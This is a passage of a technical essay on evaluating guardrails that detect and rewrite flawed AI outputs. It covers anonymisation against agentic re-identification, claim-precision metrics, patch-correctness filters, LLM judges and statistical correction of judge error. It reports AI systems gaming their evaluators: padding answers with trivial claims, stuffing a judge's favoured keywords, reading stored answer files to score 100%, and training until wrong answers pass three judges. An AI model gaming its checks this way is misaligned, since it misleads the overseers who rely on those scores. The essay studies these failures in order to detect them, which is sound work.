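protection = 1 − Σ*A*ᵢ / Σ*O*ᵢ,

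where *O*ᵢ is the number of personal facts about person *i* that the original reveals, and *A*ᵢ is the number an attacker can still infer after cleaning. A partly correct inference counts as half.

The tests covered 144 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 151 short online texts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. On the rulings, a redactor built for legal documents masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, but protected only 33.0% of the personal facts.

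With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, the adversarial method protected 87.0% of the facts in the online texts but only 35.9% in the rulings. This is partly because it was designed to protect one person per text, and a ruling mentions four on average. Even for that one person, it protected only 45.0% of the facts. The rulings are also about 15 times as long as the online texts, which gives an attacker many more clues. Simply instructing GPT-4.1 to redact listed categories protected 67.4% of the facts in the rulings, but left the rulings less readable and further from the originals.

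These percentages give every fact the same weight, so revealing somebody's sex counts as much as revealing a passport number.

### Attackers with a search engine

Web search lets an attacker identify a person from clues in a text. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 real interviews about how people use AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names. An AI agent with web search had already identified the likely speakers. The researchers cleaned the interviews in several ways and had three models try to identify the speakers again. They also measured how useful the cleaned interviews remained by counting how many of 4,758 pairs a language model could still recover. Each pair linked a fact about a speaker to something the speaker said.

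| Cleaning method | Speakers identified, of 53 (range over three attackers) | Useful pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's free redactor | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial method with eight fixed attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with attributes chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 69.4–76.1% |
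| Word-by-word differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA, the researchers' own system, extends the adversarial method. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the speaker, such as an unusual project. The adversarial loop then finds the passages to blank out. A model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks, and AURA chooses the set that leaks the least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses the least information. It leaves the rest of the interview unchanged.

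Most of the privacy gain seems to come from the first step. When AURA used the same model as the older method and only the eight fixed attributes, attackers identified an average of about 11 speakers with either method. In that comparison, AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful pairs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 12.7, so the true advantage could be close to zero.

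Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated interviews from public facts about 822 real people so that they would know who each speaker was. They then tested several ways of cleaning 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had identified the speaker. Masking names and other entities reduced the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but the strongest attacker, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the speakers.

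Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones reduced the average to 34.2%. But it made the interviews false, and some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. A better repair was to train a small model on the attackers' records to mark the phrases that had given speakers away. Redacting those phrases reduced the average to 35.1% without adding anything false. The redaction removed 2.64% of the characters, while ordinary masking changed 0.42%.

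Wen and Li also instructed the attackers not to identify anyone. In 58% of the answers that withheld a name, the attacker still described the speaker in detail. One of these answers described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two of the person's institutions. A guardrail that checked only for personal names would pass that answer, and the description would work well as a search query.

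### How precision rewards saying less

To check facts, a guardrail often splits an answer into single claims and looks for support for each in a trusted source. The usual score is precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims.

A corrector can raise this score without correcting anything. Suppose a draft makes 10 claims and the source supports 7 of them.

| What the corrector does | Claims | Supported | Precision |
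|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Corrects the 3 unsupported claims | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Deletes the 3 unsupported claims | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Keeps only 2 safe claims | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Adds 20 trivially true claims | 30 | 27 | 90% |

The answers in the second, third and fourth rows get the same score, although one has five times as many correct claims as another. In the last row, all three errors remain.

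*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model can learn to raise its score by stating the obvious. The paper used FActScore, a popular measure of claim precision, to grade short biographies. Ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B scored 54.0%. After training on examples full of statements such as that a footballer plays football, the same model scored 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with the same training.

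Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It gives each claim *c* a weight,

*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | *H*),

where *H* is a list of things true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". *P* is the probability of the claim given that list, so an obvious claim gets a weight near zero. CORE then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, which also removes repetition. With this filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones from Mistral-7B 36.2% and those from GPT-2 only 0.7%.

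CORE does not solve the problem of deletion. An answer cut from ten claims to two would still score 100% if those two were informative and well supported, even if the user needed the other eight. A tester can detect that loss only by comparing the answer with the original or with what the user asked for.

### Scoring support and preservation separately

RARR, an influential early system, came with a measure that makes this comparison. The system turns a passage into questions, searches the web for evidence, and edits the passage only where the evidence disagrees. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) scored each result in two ways.

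Attribution, *A*, is the share of sentences in the revised text that the evidence fully supports. Preservation, *P*, compares the revised text *y* with the original *x*:

*P* = *I* × max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0).

*I* is 1 if human raters judge that the revision completely preserves the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns *x* into *y*. Changing "You are not eligible" to "You are eligible" deletes 4 of 20 characters, so *P* is 0.8 if the raters accept that the text still serves its purpose. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

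*F* = 2*AP* / (*A* + *P*),

which is low if either part is low. A corrector that copies the draft keeps its unsupported claims and gains nothing on *A*. One that replaces the draft with a page from an encyclopedia gets full marks on *A* and probably none on *P*.

On factual answers from PaLM, a Google model, an older corrector called EFEC raised attribution from 35.4% to 48.3%, while RARR raised it only to 43.4%. But EFEC preserved the intent of 16% of the passages, and RARR preserved 90%. RARR therefore ranked higher on the score that combines attribution and preservation, with 57.0 to EFEC's 17.1.

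One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission, gave the year the commission was created, and stated that it had reported in 2016. EFEC reduced this to a single sentence about when the commission was created. RARR corrected 2016 to 2015 and left everything else unchanged.

RARR's edits also made the passages more useful. The short answers that PaLM extracted from them were about 5% more accurate after revision. When a passage already had nearly full support, RARR left it unchanged 90% of the time.

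RARR also made new errors. A passage correctly stated that a television series had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page about watching the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. The new sentence might well pass a check against that page. In another passage, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

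### A cardiology corrector, checked claim by claim

RARR used models from 2022, but newer correctors can also introduce errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease without seeing the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, for up to three rounds. Three runs with each of four methods of searching the guidelines gave 1,920 final answers.

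The researchers then examined all 606 of the checker's first-round objections by hand. Only 284 (47%) concerned real errors. In another 235, the checker was wrong because the claim agreed with the guidelines. The rest concerned claims from other sources or from a different version of the guidelines.

Many objections concerned the same claim in different runs. Grouping them gives 59 wrong claims and 75 that the checker had rejected by mistake:

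| What happened to the claim | Wrong claims | Correct claims rejected by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the objection | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The corrector fixed nearly two thirds of the wrong claims. But of the true claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, it turned a fifth into errors and weakened almost another quarter. A corrector that has to "fix" a true statement can make it false or make it vague enough to pass the check.

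Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure covers only claims the checker still rejected at the end. A hospital doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, with a wide margin of error (roughly 95 to 963 claims). That estimate amounts to nearly one wrong claim for every four answers. All five errors the doctor found were small deviations rather than inventions, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

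The second model, GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, could have prevented some of the damage. It agreed with 234 of the 284 valid objections but with only 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. If the guardrail had rewritten a claim only when both models rejected it, the share of objections that were valid would have risen from 47% to 61%, but it would have left 50 instances of real errors uncorrected. Running the original checker more often catches more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the known wrong claims, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

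## Telling correct repairs from wrong ones automatically

In the cardiology study, a second model could have overruled some of the checker's mistaken objections. A second filter can also reject repairs that the first checker wrongly passed. If it passes a share *f*₂ of the wrong repairs that reach it and a share *s*₂ of the correct ones, it multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct repairs by *f*₂/*s*₂. The filter helps only if *f*₂/*s*₂ is below 1, and lower values are better.

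Program repair researchers have built three kinds of filter to catch wrong patches that pass every test. Static filters analyse the patch without running it and flag suspicious changes. Dynamic filters run the patched program on more inputs or track how its behaviour changes. Learned filters are classifiers trained on patches that people have labelled correct or wrong.

### Suspicious changes

One static method uses anti-patterns, which are forbidden kinds of change, such as deleting a feature. A tool rejects a patch that matches an anti-pattern even if the patch passes all the tests, as the survey *Program Repair* (2022) explains. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried seven anti-patterns on 139 passing Java patches, 110 of them wrong and 29 correct. The anti-patterns rejected 27 of the wrong patches and one of the correct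 ones.

Rules like these take little effort and made few mistakes here, but they catch only familiar faults. For the leave chatbot, a rule against replacing an answer with "Please ask HR" would catch rewrite (b) but miss rewrite (c). It would also reject an honest referral on a question the handbook doesn't cover.

Limiting how much code a patch may change worked badly as a filter. Xiong and colleagues found that a limit strict enough to reject 56% of the wrong patches would also have rejected two thirds of the correct ones.

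### Comparing behaviour before and after

Their own dynamic filter, PATCH-SIM, assumes that a correct patch changes what the program does on the failing tests and changes little on the tests that already passed. It records the sequence of statements that each test runs before the patch (*a*) and after it (*b*), and computes

distance = 1 − *L* / max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two sequences, and *L* is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in both in the same order. If a test used to run ten statements and the patch makes the program skip four of them, the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest distance on any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests.

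One patch in the sample was for a charting program that stopped with an error when it had no data to draw. The patch made the drawing function return immediately, so the program drew nothing. Every test passed because the tests checked only for errors. But comparing test runs revealed that the patch was wrong, because a test with a different chart had run the whole drawing function before the patch and skipped it afterwards.

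The filter also generates new inputs. Nobody has specified the right results for these, so the filter labels each one as passing or failing to match the existing test with the most similar execution. Adding the new inputs raised the number of wrong patches rejected from 54 to 62 of 110. The filter kept all 29 correct patches, so filtering raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%.

Xiong and colleagues also ran the filter on 194 fixes written by developers, and it rejected 16 of them (8.2%). In 10 of the 16, the program behaved almost as before but ran different code, for example by calling another function that does the same job. The perfect score on the 29 correct patches is weak evidence, because a filter that wrongly rejects 8.2% of correct patches would still keep all 29 about one time in twelve.

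A guardrail could apply this idea by accepting a rewrite only if the flagged sentence changes and the others stay much the same. This would catch many rewrites that lose content, but would also reject good ones that reorganise the answer.

### Running more tests

More tests help only if there is a way to tell whether the new results are right. In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) used two rules that hold for almost any program, which are that it should not crash and should not misuse memory. Their filter, Opad, makes hundreds or thousands of new inputs per bug by randomly altering existing ones. It rejects a patch if the patched program breaks a rule on any input that the buggy program handled safely. Comparing the two programs avoids blaming a correct patch for other bugs that were already there.

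Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75%) for bugs in large C programs. But adding it to the repair tool SPR raised the number of bugs SPR fixed correctly only from 11 to 12. SPR tries candidate patches in order, so it fixes a bug correctly only if the candidates include a correct patch and Opad rejects every wrong one before it. If ten wrong patches come first and Opad has an independent 75% chance of rejecting each, it will reject all ten only about 6% of the time.

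How well the rules work also depends on the programming language. Java already prevents most memory errors, and when Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to their Java patches, it rejected none of the 110 wrong ones at first and only 3 after they gave it more tests.

A correct version of the program allows a much stricter comparison. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated random tests from the developers' fix and flagged any patch that behaved differently. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled wrong (72%). They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. These 16 are the disputed patches described earlier, and six of them were false alarms. Some false alarms came from inputs the program was never meant to accept, and three occurred because the developers' fix was imperfect or included an optimisation.

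This method is useful for auditing a repair tool on old bugs, but it can't filter repairs of new ones, because the reference exists only after somebody has fixed the bug. A guardrail usually can't use it either, because nobody has written the correct answer to the employee's question in advance.

### Learned filters and base rates

*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned filter for patches. Labelled patches are scarce, so training starts with about 485,000 unlabelled pieces of code. Eighteen rules rewrite each piece without changing its meaning, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. The model learns to produce similar internal representations for versions of the same code. It then learns to classify patches as correct or incorrect from 2,274 labelled examples, which the same rules expand to 10,983.

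Zhang and colleagues report 88.35% accuracy, 87.50% precision and 88.69% recall on the 2,274 patches. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* had earlier compared more than 500 models on a benchmark of the same size, and found accuracies of 80% to 84% for the best model of each type.

The three ComPass figures imply that about half of the patches were correct and half were wrong, and that the filter classified about 88% of each group correctly. Real repair tools can produce a much smaller share of correct patches. Yang, Wang and Lou (2022), in *Attention*, collected 1,988 passing patches from PraPR, a tool that tries every edit in a large predefined set, and only 83 were correct.

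Suppose a filter correctly classifies 88% of the correct patches and 88% of the wrong ones in that collection. It would keep 73 of the 83 correct patches, but also 229 of the 1,905 wrong ones, so only 24% of the patches it kept would be correct. In a collection where half the patches were correct, that figure would be 88%. A filter that rejected every patch in the original collection would be 96% accurate but useless, because it would keep none of the correct ones.

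Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the filter works as well on the new patches. Wu and colleagues report that when Yang, Wang and Lou retested nine filters on the PraPR patches, those based on similarity or learning performed worse. PATCH-SIM rejected 3 of the 10 correct patches it could process and 210 of the 493 wrong ones, so its *f*₂/*s*₂ was 0.82, up from 0.44 in the original study.

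Artificially balancing a dataset can also give a classifier a shortcut. *APPT* (2023), which describes the filter that ComPass was meant to improve, used a large dataset drawn partly from a pool in which 98.6% of the patches were wrong. The dataset's creators added simple fixes written by people to make up for the lack of correct patches. A classifier trained on that mixture could score well by learning to tell human code from machine code.

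### Filters against random picking

Williams and colleagues tested filters on the mix of correct and wrong patches that repair tools actually produce. Their main collection has 819 patches, 129 of them correct, from ten tools. They chose two filters from each family but left one filter out of the main comparison because it crashed on more than half of the patches.

Their baseline is a developer who reads patches in random order. If *K* of *N* patches are correct and the developer reads *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one correct patch is

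1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose there are five patches, two of them correct, and the developer reads two. There are ten possible pairs, and three contain only wrong patches, so the chance is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. Reading a third patch raises it to 90%, and reading a fourth makes success certain.

For each bug, Williams and colleagues compared the number of patches needed for a 95% chance with the number a developer would have to read after using a filter, in the worst case. The table also gives each filter's *f*₂/*s*₂, calculated from their results.

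| Filter | Family | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | *f*₂/*s*₂ | Seconds per patch | Bugs where random picking did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness filter | Static | 54% | 51% | 0.94 | 7 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Learned | 45% | 13% | 0.29 | 8 | 34 of 45 (76%) |
| Invalidator | Dynamic | 92% | 65% | 0.71 | 186 | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| Tian's classifier | Learned | 27% | 29% | 1.07 | 1 | 38 of 45 (84%) |
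| FIXCHECK | Dynamic | – | – | – | 70 | 43 of 45 (96%) |

The paper's abstract overstates the result in saying that random picking "outperforms" the filters in 71% to 96% of cases. The count includes ties, as well as 16 bugs on which no filter could have won because every patch was correct. On the other 29 bugs, the naturalness filter beat random picking 13 times and FIXCHECK beat it twice, which is still a poor result for tools designed to save developers work.

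The comparison puts filters at a disadvantage partly because there was often little sorting to do. For more than half of the bugs, a developer reading patches in random order had at least an 85% chance of finding a correct one within the first three.

A guardrail, by contrast, shows the user only one rewrite, so the shares of correct and wrong repairs that a filter keeps matter more. LLM4PatchCorrect looks useful by that standard, because 40% of the patches it kept were correct, compared with 16% without a filter. But it rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, which in a guardrail would mean replacing good answers with refusals.

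The naturalness filter scores how predictable code looks, on the theory that odd code is more likely to be wrong. It rejected 49% of the wrong patches in the first collection but only 23% in a second, written by the language model RepairLLaMA. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because code from language models looks more natural. Any filter that relies on fluency to judge rewritten answers would have the same weakness.

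Wu and colleagues describe another study that measured how filtering affected finished repairs. Across ten repair tools, the first patch offered was correct in 176 cases without a filter and in 127 with the PATCH-SIM filter. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the number to 185, so filtering can help.

### How far reviewers agree

All these error rates depend on labels from people. In the study of 35 professional developers mentioned earlier, the five reviewers of each patch all agreed on 118 of 189 patches (62%). They judged whether the generated patch was equivalent in meaning to the correct one (*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, 2018). Reviewers of a chatbot's answer seldom have a correct version to compare it with.

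The reviewers could have been good at the task and still all agreed on only 62% of the patches. That would happen if each of the five were right 91% of the time, independently, and the majority would then be right about 99% of the time. But some patches mislead several people at once. Ye and colleagues describe one that three repair tools produced independently. One tool's researchers labelled it correct, another's labelled it wrong, and the third's were unsure. The outside reviewers judged it wrong. After an email discussion, the researchers who had labelled it wrong and those who had been unsure agreed that it was correct.

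### Judging models for text

A rewritten text answer can't be run on new inputs, so the second filter for text is usually a language model judge. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it can compare the text with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct texts passed and the share of wrong ones rejected, on 500 pairs. The judge scored 64.5% with nothing to compare against, 85.2% with relevant background knowledge and 91.9% with a reference answer, while guessing would score 50%.

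A reference answer helps the judge partly because correct answers often just repeat it. When many answers are acceptable, a reference can make the judge less accurate. On a set of 310 summaries, a judge with a reference summary marked more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. This is a reason to give the leave chatbot's judge the relevant part of the handbook rather than a single reference answer.

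Without a reference answer, judging models tend to rate responses generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judging models on responses to 5,000 prompts. The models gave the same response different ratings on different runs, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. Raising the pass mark alone can't fix this, because good and bad responses often get the same high score.

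Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheaper judging model with three language models. When the cheaper model misjudged an answer on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. The median verdict of the three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. The researchers chose the best judge using the same data, which favours that judge in the comparison.

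Zhou, whose training experiment produced wrong answers that judges found convincing, also tried requiring approval from three judges, each a model from a different family. Even then, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Shared errors explain only part of this, because each judge was so lenient that about 47% would have passed even if their errors had been independent. Training the model that wrote the answers to satisfy all three judges raised the share of wrong answers that passed to 73%.

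### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that a judge let through far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. Only 1.2% of the wrong answers passed, compared with 71.9% when the judge was just told to recompute the answer before deciding. The model was the same and could see the candidate answer in both cases, so the improvement came from making the judge commit to its own answer first.

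A judge that works this way passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it solves a share *a* of the problems that the writer got wrong, and its own answer is truly independent of the writer's, then

*f*₂ ≤ 1 − *a*.

In Zhou's experiment, *a* was about 0.93, so the limit was 7%. The formula also shows when the remedy will fail. On programming problems, larger judges improved when they had to answer first, but a small judge that could rarely solve the problems did slightly worse.

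Gozel found both outcomes in the programming experiments described earlier. On the interval-merging task, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs in the two runs had scored highly despite being faulty. Making the judge answer first reduced both numbers to zero. On the duration-reading task, the same change raised the numbers from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations and the search therefore favoured programs with the same fault.

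A developer can look for this problem in advance by having the judge solve some tasks and checking its answers independently. Gozel did this for a few pence per model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Neither model solved the duration task. Haiku was also the better judge of intervals, giving high scores to only 4 faulty programs under the standard method. Opus usually got the interval task wrong, so its success there when it answered first may have been partly luck.

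Few developers are likely to get this protection by default. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge set-ups from eight popular toolkits, and none made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine used the weaker instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible.

For the leave chatbot, the judge would read the handbook and write down "eligible; apply at least 30 days ahead" before comparing the rewrite with its own answer. It should then reject (b), which answers neither point, and (c), which contradicts the second. If it had only the company's original rules, it would have no information about the notice period and could pass (c), as the first checker did. Zhou's best results also come from mathematics problems, where a program can compare two numbers exactly. If the rewrite says "apply about a month ahead", the judge still has to decide whether that matches its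 own answer.

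## How to evaluate a guardrail that rewrites

A judge that answers first may reject rewrite (c), but the company still needs to know how often its whole guardrail delivers a good answer. The six steps below are a proposed way to measure this. They combine methods from studies of program repair, text rewriting and AI judges, but the combination is untested.

1. Write down the goal separately from the checker, because the checker can't reveal what it leaves out. For the leave chatbot, the goal might be "The answer agrees with the staff handbook and tells employees whether they can take the leave and when to apply."
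2. Fix a set of flagged outputs before running anything, so that nobody can drop the awkward ones later. Include some that the checker flagged by mistake, since only these can reveal needless changes.
3. Run the guardrail and four baselines on the same outputs with the same budget, because a pass rate means little if a crude method can match it. The baselines are blocking, blind retrying, deleting the flagged part, and a stock evasive answer.
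4. Apply held-out checks of a different kind from the one in the loop, because a similar check may miss the same faults.
5. Have people compare the request, the original output and the rewrite without knowing which method produced it, so that their opinion of the method can't affect the label. They label each rewrite correct, residual violation, lost content, needless change or uncertain.
6. Report results per flagged output as well as per passing repair, because a guardrail can improve the second figure just by blocking the difficult cases.

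### Baselines and held-out checks

Three baselines help interpret the pass rate. Deletion shows how often an output can pass just by having text removed, as Kali did with code in program repair. A stock answer, such as "Please ask HR", shows whether the checker accepts text that gives no information. Blocking is the zero point, since it lets through no answers, good or bad.

Comparing feedback with blind retrying, in which the model tries again without feedback, shows how much the feedback contributes. In the RAIL Guard study, Verma and colleagues tested 22 flagged answers about customer support. Giving feedback to the original model got 95.5% of them to pass, and so did blind retrying. All the methods could make up to three attempts, but blind retrying typically used all three and the others used two, so an evaluation should record the number of attempts used as well as the limit.

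A held-out check should look for something different from what the checker looks for. The leave chatbot's loop uses a logic engine, so the company could add a judge that reads the handbook and answers the question before seeing the chatbot's answer, plus a program that checks whether the chatbot gave a clear yes or no. Re-identification tests suit guardrails that remove personal data, and preservation scores suit those that correct facts. Evaluators can plant faults to find out what each check misses.

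*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what can happen without such a check. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI agent that reviewed contracts, and a judging model scored the agent's explanations. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so the program had the agent put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. A second judge that favored the same keywords would also have shown an improvement.

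Wahi also recommends planting a test case that a system can pass only if it has access to the answer. In an early test, agents found stored answers in their working folder and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. They scored 68.1% after losing access to the folder. A faulty case had exposed the problem because its official answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and the agents reported the same violation. For the leave chatbot, the company could give one test question a false official answer of 45 days' notice. If 45 days appears in a rewrite, the answers have leaked.

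### Setting up the human review

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, is a good model for step 5. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they gave a main reason for each rejection, such as a fault in the core function, damage to other code, or poor style.

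The study also included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must have reflected taste or chance. The automated tests' pass rate for AI patches was 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Scoring the tests and the maintainers relative to their own acceptance rates for the human patches reduced the gap to 24 points. A guardrail evaluation needs similar controls, such as answers written by an HR officer.

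The evaluation also needs controls with known faults, because reviewers miss things. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes a human check of 60 AI-written outputs that reduced the share with at least one fabrication only from 96.7% to 75.0%. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the dropped qualifiers and plausible new claims. A rewriter can easily introduce faults like these, for instance by dropping "at least" from "at least 30 days".

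Reviewers should also follow a fixed order. They first check whether the original output broke the written goal. If it didn't, they label the rewrite a needless change. If it did, they check whether the rewrite still breaks the goal, which is a residual violation, and then whether it dropped something the user needed. When a rewrite has both faults, they can note both but should count it once, as a residual violation.

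### An invented evaluation

The figures in this example are invented. The company collects 400 flagged answers about parental leave, each with a real fault. It puts answers flagged by mistake in a separate set, where the right result is no change.

The guardrail makes up to three attempts per answer, and 380 of the 400 pass. Two HR officers label a random sample of 100 passing rewrites. They find 62 correct, 14 with residual violations, 18 with lost content and 6 uncertain. The company does the same for blind retrying and deletion, and scales each sample up to 400 flagged answers:

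| Method | Passed | Correct | Residual violation | Lost content | Uncertain | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting guardrail | 380 | 236 | 53 | 68 | 23 | 20 |
| Blind retry | 280 | 196 | 56 | 17 | 11 | 120 |
| Deletion | 380 | 91 | 38 | 236 | 15 | 20 |
| Stock answer | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The headline pass rate is 380/400, or 95%. The officers read 100 of the passing rewrites and judged 62% of them correct, so the correct-repair rate is 0.95 × 62% = 59% of flagged outputs, or 65% if all the uncertain rewrites turn out to be correct. The small sample adds a sampling error of about 9 percentage points either way.

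Deletion passes the check as often as the rewriting guardrail but is correct for only 23% of flagged outputs. The rewriter leads blind retrying by 25 percentage points on passing but by only 10 on correct repairs, with a margin of error of about 11, so the company can't yet be sure that rewriting is better than retrying. Labelling both methods' answers to the same 100 requests would probably narrow that margin.

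Bad repairs can look rare when they are counted as a share of all answers. Suppose the chatbot's checker flags 4% of all answers. The guardrail's 121 bad repairs are then 1.2% of all answers, but 30% of flagged answers and 32% of delivered repairs. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) makes the same point about systems that correct a model's predictions when one type of input is missing. If a system corrects only 5% of cases, harmful corrections can't exceed 5% of all cases, even if every correction does harm. In the paper's tests, corrections helped on average, but 17% to 32% of them made a prediction noticeably worse.

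### Correcting for an imperfect judge

HR officers can label 100 rewrites but not thousands. A judging model can, and if the company knows how often the judge is wrong, it can adjust the result. Let *t* be the true share of correct repairs and *q* the share the judge approves. Let *g* and *b* be the judge's approval rates for good and bad repairs. Then

*q* = *tg* + (1 − *t*)*b*,

and solving for *t* gives

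*t* = (*q* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for AI judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose the company runs its judge on the 94 rewrites to which the officers gave a definite label. The judge approves 95% of the 62 correct ones and 40% of the 32 bad ones. Three months later, it approves 80% of 2,000 new passing repairs. The corrected rate is

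(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.73, or 73%.

The judge's raw figure was therefore 7 points too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the figure would be too low for a very good guardrail, because the judge would have few bad repairs to wrongly approve and many good ones to wrongly reject. With these values of *g* and *b*, this happens whenever the true rate is above 89%.

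Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate the margin of error. Without their adjustments for small samples, it is

1.96 × √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₁ ) / (*g* − *b*),

where *n* is the number of repairs the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good repairs used to measure *b* and *g*. Here the margin is about 12 points. Scoring more repairs would barely reduce it, because more than half of the uncertainty comes from having only 32 bad repairs.

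If the officers instead labelled 94 of the new repairs themselves and used no judge, the margin would be only about 9 points. Lee and colleagues compared these two approaches for seven judging models on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from users' votes, and human labels alone gave the more precise estimate every time. On another benchmark, one judge did better than human labels alone.

The company can also combine the human labels with the judge's verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes PPI++, which starts with an estimate from human labels on a sample of the new repairs. If the judge approves a larger share of all the new repairs than of that sample, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the method raises the estimate. With 94 fresh labels, this would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

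### When the correction fails

The formula still works if the share of good repairs changes, but Lee and colleagues assume that *g* and *b* stay the same. That assumption is least safe when developers have tuned the rewriter, because its repairs may shift towards whatever the judge accepts.

In the example, the correct share seems to have risen from 62% to 73% in three months. But suppose the rewriter has learned to sound more authoritative, and the judge now approves 55.5% of bad repairs instead of 40%. The formula then gives

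(0.80 − 0.555) / (0.95 − 0.555) = 0.62.

The guardrail has not improved at all. The company can't distinguish these two cases without labelling some of the new repairs.

Zhou's training experiment provides a real and much worse case. Before training, the judge approved 72% of all answers, including 96% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. Putting those rates into the formula gives an accuracy of about 21%, which was correct. After training, the judge approved 94% of answers. With the old values of *g* and *b*, the formula would give an accuracy above 90%, but the real accuracy was 20%. Measuring *b* again would reveal the problem, but the estimate would still be unreliable. The difference *g* − *b* had fallen to 0.06, so an error of one percentage point in *q* would change the estimate by about 17 points.

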